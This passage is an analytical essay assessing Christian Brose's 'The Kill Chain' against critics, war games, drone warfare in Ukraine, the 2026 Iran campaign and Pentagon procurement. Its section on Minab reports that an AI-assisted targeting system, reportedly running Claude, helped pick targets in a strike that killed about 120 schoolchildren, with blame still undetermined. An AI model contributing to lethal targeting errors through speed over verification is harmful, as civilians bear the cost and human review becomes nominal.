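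In Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Michael Beckley cited a similar warning from a former Pentagon official, who claimed in 2019 that the US military routinely "gets its ass handed to it" in simulated wars with China. That official, David Ochmanek of RAND, was also the lead author of the 2017 RAND report that Brose quotes in the essay, and he took part that same year when Brose and McCain used such simulations to alarm senators. His warning and Brose's therefore don't independently confirm each other.

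In a war game, players on each side choose their moves, and rules or umpires decide the results. War games are good for finding weaknesses. If missiles destroy parked fighters in game after game, planners know they should spread the aircraft out or build shelters. But war games can't establish the odds of losing a real war, because their results depend on assumptions about missile accuracy, ammunition stocks and whether Japan joins in. Designers also tend to choose hard scenarios, since they learn little from easy victories, so a long record of defeats may partly reflect that choice.

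The best public comparison is *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It describes 24 runs of a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which used unclassified data and fixed rules but varied the assumptions between runs. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan stopped the invasion. The United States usually lost two aircraft carriers and hundreds of aircraft, most of them on the ground. It also ran out of long-range cruise missiles in a week, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Newser's *War Game Results Don't Bode Well for US Military*.

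These results contradict the idea that the United States would almost always lose, but they support Brose's fears about carriers and bases. They give less support to his remedy, because submarines, and bombers firing long-range missiles from a safe distance, did much of the damage to the Chinese fleet, and both are crewed legacy platforms. The shortage of missiles is a good argument for mass, but more in ammunition than in autonomous vehicles.

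In 2024, CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on 15 runs of a war game that included nuclear weapons. The pressure to use them was greatest when the Chinese players faced defeat, so if Brose's strategy of denial worked, it could bring about the nuclear crisis he hopes to avoid. In 2025, CSIS reported on 26 games about a Chinese blockade, in which energy was Taiwan's weakest point. Denial helps less against a blockade, because fuel ships have to reach port safely, and sinking Chinese vessels may not be enough to ensure that.

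### Where the essay and the book traveled

Specialists read the essay soon after it appeared. On May 2, 2019, Marlowe, McGrath and Preble (2019) discussed it under the question "Is Anything Different This Time?" in *The Revolution in Military Affairs*, an episode of a War on the Rocks podcast. That September, a journal of Taiwan's defense ministry printed a Chinese translation, *新一代軍事事務革新* (2019).

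The book's most prominent reader was probably General Charles Q. Brown, who became head of the US Air Force in August 2020. Within weeks he published *Accelerate Change or Lose*, and in a footnote he listed the book first among recent warnings that the country was losing its military advantages. Brown wrote that war games suggested "mission failure" if the service adapted too slowly, and he wanted officials to argue about capabilities instead of platforms. He also cited two other publications with similar warnings, so the footnote doesn't prove that Brose changed Brown's mind. Brown still wanted the service to remain "the most dominant and respected Air Force in the world", which is hard to reconcile with Brose's idea of defense without dominance.

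Reviewers mostly praised Brose's account of how the Pentagon buys weapons. Martin Cook (2020) wrote in the Naval War College Review that the book should be "required reading" for defense scholars and officers. Zakheim agreed with Brose's account and gave examples from his own experience. When he suggested replacing some older programs in 1981, an army general told him, "The program is locked in." Twenty years later, a senior officer told Rumsfeld that he couldn't redirect 10 percent of the budget, and Rumsfeld stormed out of the meeting.

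### Objections to the book

Hammes also found the book worth reading, but he writes that Brose offers no way to change the incentives that lead Congress to protect legacy systems, and that without one "no solution can succeed".

This criticism is slightly unfair. Brose would bring back earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, as long as the sponsors identify themselves and give their reasons. He told the Brookings audience that the Predator drone began as an earmark because the air force didn't want it. He would also merge the committees that set defense policy with those that provide the money, since the Pentagon can play one against the other. And he recalled how Congress and the Pentagon together stopped a plan to replace the J-STARS radar aircraft, despite the jobs at stake. These measures would help members who already want change. But a member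 whose district builds fighters would still have good reason to defend them, and could use an earmark to do it, so Hammes is right about the main gap.

Lynch objects that Brose treats destroying targets as the same as winning wars. He argues that the United States, with the military Brose describes, might have beaten Saddam Hussein's army faster in 2003 and then made the same political mistakes. Brose said at Brookings that competition with China goes far beyond the military, and that he would consider it a victory if rivals decided every day not to pick a fight. Lynch's criticism is strongest for wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, where killing opponents didn't settle who would govern. It matters less for Taiwan, because sinking an invasion fleet would achieve most of the political aim. Even then, Washington would need a way to end the war before China rebuilt the fleet and tried again.

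Mitchell White, a former army officer, is mainly concerned with distance in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain*. He complains that Brose recommends Silicon Valley's methods without adapting them to the wide oceans on either side of the United States. To deal with distance, Brose would station large numbers of autonomous systems and missiles in Asia and Europe before a war, and eventually build factories there for replacements. White replies that protecting those places would require the dominance Brose says the country must do without.

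White has a good case about the factories, which can't move and would be obvious targets. His case is weaker for missile launchers, which can hide and keep moving on allied territory even if nobody controls the surrounding sea. He also finds no discussion of how to defend the new force against cyberattack. This omission is serious because the force's machines would share so much software.

Daniel Sukman (2021), an army strategist writing in Joint Force Quarterly, adds that Brose wants more drones without a tested concept for using them. He cites Future Combat Systems, an army program to build a family of networked vehicles, as a warning against moving too fast. The Pentagon canceled the program in 2009. Brose's contests would catch some bad ideas early, but they would select equipment, and by Krepinevich's definition a revolution also needs new ways of operating and new organizations.

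The harshest review came from the journalist Andrew Cockburn in the London Review of Books. He regards Brose as a defender of the status quo who poses as a maverick, and accuses him of exaggerating China's abilities so that more money goes to "the right hands". He notes Brose's job at Anduril and mocks Brose's plan to win over defense lobbyists by promising that their clients will earn just as much from the new programs.

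The conflict of interest is real, since a 5 percent fund open to start-ups could be very valuable to Anduril. But Brose had made the core of his argument while he still worked for the Senate. He also told the Brookings audience that the military would have to change with less money, which doesn't fit the charge that he was trying to enlarge the budget. Anduril could still profit from a smaller budget if it won a larger share. The CSIS games independently found Chinese missiles very dangerous to American ships and bases. His commercial interest is a better reason to doubt his claims about what cheap autonomous weapons can do.

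## Critics of the revolution claim, and the evidence of later wars and purchases

Most reviewers of *The Kill Chain* accepted that warfare was changing but disputed Brose's remedy. Other critics doubted that the change was a revolution, and two of them responded to the essay in 2019.

### Two replies from 2019

Adam Wunische, a doctoral candidate and army veteran, answered Brose in *Nothing New*, published in The National Interest. He counted five military revolutions since the 1300s. The rise of the nation-state brought order to armies, the French Revolution filled them with nationalistic soldiers, and industry let states supply millions of men at once. Late in the First World War, armies learned to survive modern firepower by advancing in small units and combining different weapons. The fifth revolution came with nuclear weapons, and Wunische considered it the only one caused by weapons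 technology alone.

Wunische also argued that countermeasures soon follow any new weapon. Aircraft led to radar and anti-aircraft guns, submarines led to depth charges, and the US Air Force was already developing THOR to destroy drone swarms. He warned that armies can suffer when they overrate a new machine. In Operation Goodwood in 1944, British tank divisions attacked on their own, and small groups of German infantry with anti-tank weapons inflicted heavy losses on them. He wanted the military to keep upgrading its existing platforms and to fit the new weapons around them.

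His historical argument refutes less of the essay than he suggests, because Brose had already granted that technology would not change the nature of war and cared more about new thinking than new tools. Wunische's point about countermeasures is harder to answer, because Brose pays much more attention to the damage a swarm could do to a carrier than to how jammers could disrupt the swarm.

Schousboe (2019), in *The Pitfalls of Writing About Revolutionary Defense Technology*, quotes Brose's definition of a revolution, attributing it only to "one analyst". She uses it as an example of what she calls presentism, the old habit of seeing one's own time as uniquely turbulent and the past as calmer than it was. Her evidence is a series of official American statements. In 1990 the White House called the pace of change "breath-taking". In 1997 an official statement called the country's dangers "unprecedented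 in their complexity", and in 2018 the National Defense Strategy again described a world more volatile than any in recent memory.

These quotations are a good reason to discount urgent language, but earlier premature alarms don't make the next one false. Brose knew the history, since he lists the idea's earlier names. Schousboe also complained that defense writers neglect dull technologies, such as vehicles that protect their crews from mines. The first year and a half of the war in Ukraine gave her complaint some support, because minefields and unguided shells had a large effect on the fighting.

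### Studies of drones up to 2023

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues made the fuller scholarly case in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). They studied western Libya in 2019 and 2020, Syria from 2011 to 2021, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Many commentators had called the Nagorno-Karabakh war a triumph for drones.

They tested three popular claims: that drones slip past air defenses and so favor the attacker, that they let poor states compete with rich ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. They found no support for these claims in the three wars. Drones proved vulnerable to jamming and air defenses, they needed skilled people and expensive supporting equipment, and troops on the ground could still hide. The researchers see air warfare as a long contest between hiding and finding, and drones as one more step in it.

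Their study covers only drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and can fly for many hours at medium altitude. Brose wanted many more machines that were much cheaper. The findings count against the idea that a few large drones can replace an air force, but they don't show what happens when an army has millions of small ones.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in his Foreign Affairs essay *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that new technology had not revolutionized the war in Ukraine because both armies had adapted to it. *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), a shorter version in Military Times, gives some of his figures. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in eighteen months, and many people took this as proof that the tank was finished. But Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number of tanks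 in 1943 alone, and few people called the tank obsolete then.

Biddle made a similar calculation for artillery, which used drones mainly to find its targets. He assumed that shells and rockets caused 85 percent of Russian casualties, and worked out that Ukraine had inflicted about eight casualties for every hundred rounds. The figure was about two in the First World War and three in the Second. He saw this as steady improvement over a century rather than a sudden change. Soldiers had kept the rate down by spreading out, taking cover and hiding, and Russia had learned to jam the satellite signals that guided American-made rockets.

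### What changed in Ukraine after 2023

Biddle's evidence ends at about the time the war changed. In the summer of 2023, a Ukrainian drone commander told CNAS researchers that first-person-view drones had begun to transform the fighting (CNAS, 2025). These small, cheap aircraft carry a camera and an explosive charge, and an operator watching the video steers them into a soldier or vehicle.

Ukraine made and deployed four million drones in 2025, according to Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defense minister, in a Carnegie Endowment article that shares Brose's title. He writes that drone units have 20 percent of the military's personnel and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties. If he is right, drones have taken over the role that Biddle attributed to artillery three years earlier.

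The share may be somewhat lower. Ukraine's defense ministry counted 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January and October 25, 2026, all confirmed on video, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). Its October figure is about 1,100 a day. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026) gives the General Staff's count of Russians killed and wounded from all causes in November, about 2,270 a day. Drone strikes confirmed on video would then account for about half of Russian casualties. All these numbers come from Ukraine, which has an interest in reporting high Russian losses, but even half is a large change from 2023.

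Biddle's own measure gives a less dramatic result. Axe (2026), in *Russia Is Losing In Ukraine. Three Numbers Explain Why*, writes that 25,000 drones kill or maim 2,000 Russians a day. That is eight casualties per hundred drones, or between four and five if the ministry's daily average for October is more accurate.

| Weapon and period | Casualties per 100 fired |
|---|---|
| Artillery, First World War | About 2 |
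| Artillery, Second World War | About 3 |
| Ukrainian artillery, February 2022 to mid-2023 | About 8 |
| Ukrainian drones, autumn 2026 | About 4 to 8 |

By this rough calculation, a drone is no deadlier than a shell was in 2023. But Ukraine can now make accurate weapons by the million and use them to watch and attack anyone who moves near the front. Zagorodnyuk writes that Russia has largely given up large formations and now attacks with a handful of soldiers at a time. Of the counts Axe cites, the one most favorable to Russia puts its net gain at six square miles between August and early December.

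Biddle could reply that spreading out is the kind of adaptation he described. The disagreement is about how far that adaptation has gone. Zagorodnyuk argues that Ukraine meets the stricter definition of a revolution, with new ways of fighting and organizing as well as new machines. Brigades repair and redesign drones in their own workshops, sometimes within days. A Ukrainian network called Delta combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into one picture, and can cut the time between finding a target and attacking it to minutes or even seconds. When an army can no longer gather its troops for an attack without losing them on the way, Krepinevich's test is nearly met, at least for land war.

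The evidence from Ukraine supports Brose on cheap sensors, fast kill chains and mass, but much less on autonomy. Zagorodnyuk calls fully autonomous weapons immature and says that most of the intelligence in drone warfare is still human. Brose expected one person to direct a swarm, but Ukraine has built a large force of drone pilots.

Drones also have limits that the casualty totals don't show. When Russia attacked under fog on November 13, 2026, the daily count of Russian troops hit by Ukraine's drone forces fell from 688 to 437, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. Casualties also depend on human decisions. Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps told Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, that Russian losses were so high partly because junior commanders with a deadline could not call off a failing attack.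 The Hoover Institution notes that drones have been less useful for taking and holding ground, so armies still need armored vehicles.

### Large platforms over Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, relied heavily on the expensive aircraft and missiles that Brose distrusts. By April, when a ceasefire reduced the fighting, Iran had lost most of its air defenses and combat aircraft, according to Airforce Technology. Evidently, legacy platforms could still do great damage to a regional power.

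The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by autumn. Only one was a stealth fighter, an F-35A that Iranian ground fire damaged on March 19. It made an emergency landing, and EurAsian Times' *42 U.S. Aircraft Lost in 40 Days* called it the first stealth fighter of its generation to be hit in flight.

At least 45 of the 81 were MQ-9 Reapers, large drones of the type that Calcara and colleagues had studied. The Reaper is slow and visible on radar, so the losses confirm their finding about air defenses. The losses are mixed evidence for Brose's plan. No pilot died in a Reaper, which is an advantage, but the drone is expensive and flown by remote control, and Brose wanted something cheaper and more autonomous.

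Of the 32 crewed aircraft on the list, at least 15 were on the ground when Iran hit them. An attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia damaged five refueling tankers, and Iran later hit an E-3, one of the military's few flying radar stations, at the same base. Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three F-15E fighters, apparently by mistake, and American forces destroyed six of their own aircraft during rescue operations. Brose's warning that there would be no safe rear areas fits these losses much better than his prediction that stealth would soon stop working.

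China has far more missiles and better radar than Iran, so American bases in Japan and Guam would presumably suffer more. It's harder to predict how the F-35 would do. A single hit by a weaker opponent shows that the aircraft is vulnerable, but it isn't enough to estimate a loss rate against dense modern defenses. The war also provided little evidence about carriers under close attack, because the navy kept its main warships in the Arabian Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. No warship that could fire the navy's main air-defense interceptors entered the Persian Gulf before the ceasefire.

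### Running out of missiles

That detail about the warships comes from *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (2026), by Mark Cancian, who helped run the CSIS war games, and Chris Park. They estimate how long the United States will need to replace seven of the munitions it used heavily in the campaign. US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in 39 days, which is almost twelve years of purchases at the previous decade's average of 86 a year. Cancian and Park expect the stock to recover only in late 2030, because a missile ordered today takes about three years to arrive.

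The stock of defensive Patriot interceptors had also fallen by about 65 percent by late July, according to a think tank's estimate in ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). Each interceptor costs $3.9 million, and Iran could use up the supply with much cheaper drones and missiles, as expected from the logic of cost exchange. President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because of the shortage, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) recounts, and the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East.

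The shortages are the best evidence yet for Brose's argument that quality alone can't sustain a long war. A military that struggles to supply a campaign against Iran would have more trouble supplying a war with China. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) found in November that some stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short.

In Washington in June 2026, Brose said the United States had fired eight to ten years of Tomahawk production in a few weeks because it had too little else to fire. He drew the fairly moderate conclusion, Stassis reports, that the government should keep buying what he called "exquisite" weapons but add cheaper ones that workers with little training could build in large numbers, raising output ten or twenty times. Asked about Ukraine, he pointed to the constant cycle of invention and production rather than any single technology.

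In 2019 Brose expected swarms of intelligent machines to eventually replace large platforms. His case in June was mostly about ammunition and factories, where the evidence is much stronger and where Anduril has products to sell.

### The school in Minab

The war also tested the fast kill chain. Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, uses AI to sort through intelligence and help identify targets. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

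Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and said that a human makes the final decision.

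Until the findings appear, nobody outside the investigation can say how much software is to blame. But if the reports about old intelligence are right, Brose's account of speed has a gap, because speed helps only when the information is recent. Speed makes an attack on a missile truck more accurate because the drone's picture is only minutes old. The target file for a building may be years old, in which case moving faster only leaves less time for someone to notice that the building's use has changed.

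Human approval is a weak safeguard in that situation. An officer with five minutes to review a building listed as a barracks can check the coordinates and the choice of weapon and still approve an attack on a school. Catching the error requires newer pictures, and a commander trying to hit 1,000 targets a day may not allow time to find them. Minab is therefore strong evidence that a military should measure a kill chain by its mistakes as well as its speed, though it is weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

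### What the Pentagon bought

Before the war, Washington had tried to buy cheap autonomous systems in bulk. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of expendable autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds, fewer than Ukrainian factories were by then making in a day. Replicator did show that a senior leader could push such systems past the usual delays, as Brose had hoped.

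The Pentagon had also begun to shift money toward autonomy. Its fiscal 2026 budget request listed autonomy separately for the first time, at $13.4 billion. It also requested about $47 billion for shipbuilding, most of it for crewed ships and submarines. The autonomy request was less than 2 percent of the defense budget, well below the 5 percent Brose wanted to reserve for innovation.

That request predates the war with Iran. In its next request, for fiscal 2027, the Pentagon responded to the shortages largely by ordering more of the same missiles. Cancian and Park list 785 Tomahawks and 3,203 Patriot interceptors, and conclude that the problem is now time rather than money. Military Times reported in May 2026 that the army would also receive thousands of Anduril's cheaper Barracuda-500M cruise missiles.

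The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may matter more than any single order, since a revolution in Krepinevich's sense requires new organizations. The command would unite the Pentagon's drone efforts, and an internal memo of November 30 sets its start date as October 1, 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). If it had its own budget and promotions, it could defend autonomous systems against the older services without having to ask them for money and people.

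Anduril's contracts show old and new forces mixing. *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters* (Novelly, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 the company won the air force's contract for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, autonomous jets that accompany crewed fighters. These drones help fighter squadrons, and Brose expected the services to accept that kind most easily.

In October Anduril went further into traditional business with plans to build submarine components at a shipyard near Baltimore, in which the government will hold a stake of about 40 percent (Williams, 2026, *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*). Submarines are among the most expensive crewed platforms in the fleet, though they did well in the CSIS war games. Anduril can now profit from both the legacy force and its replacement, so it has less reason to press the Pentagon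 to choose between them.
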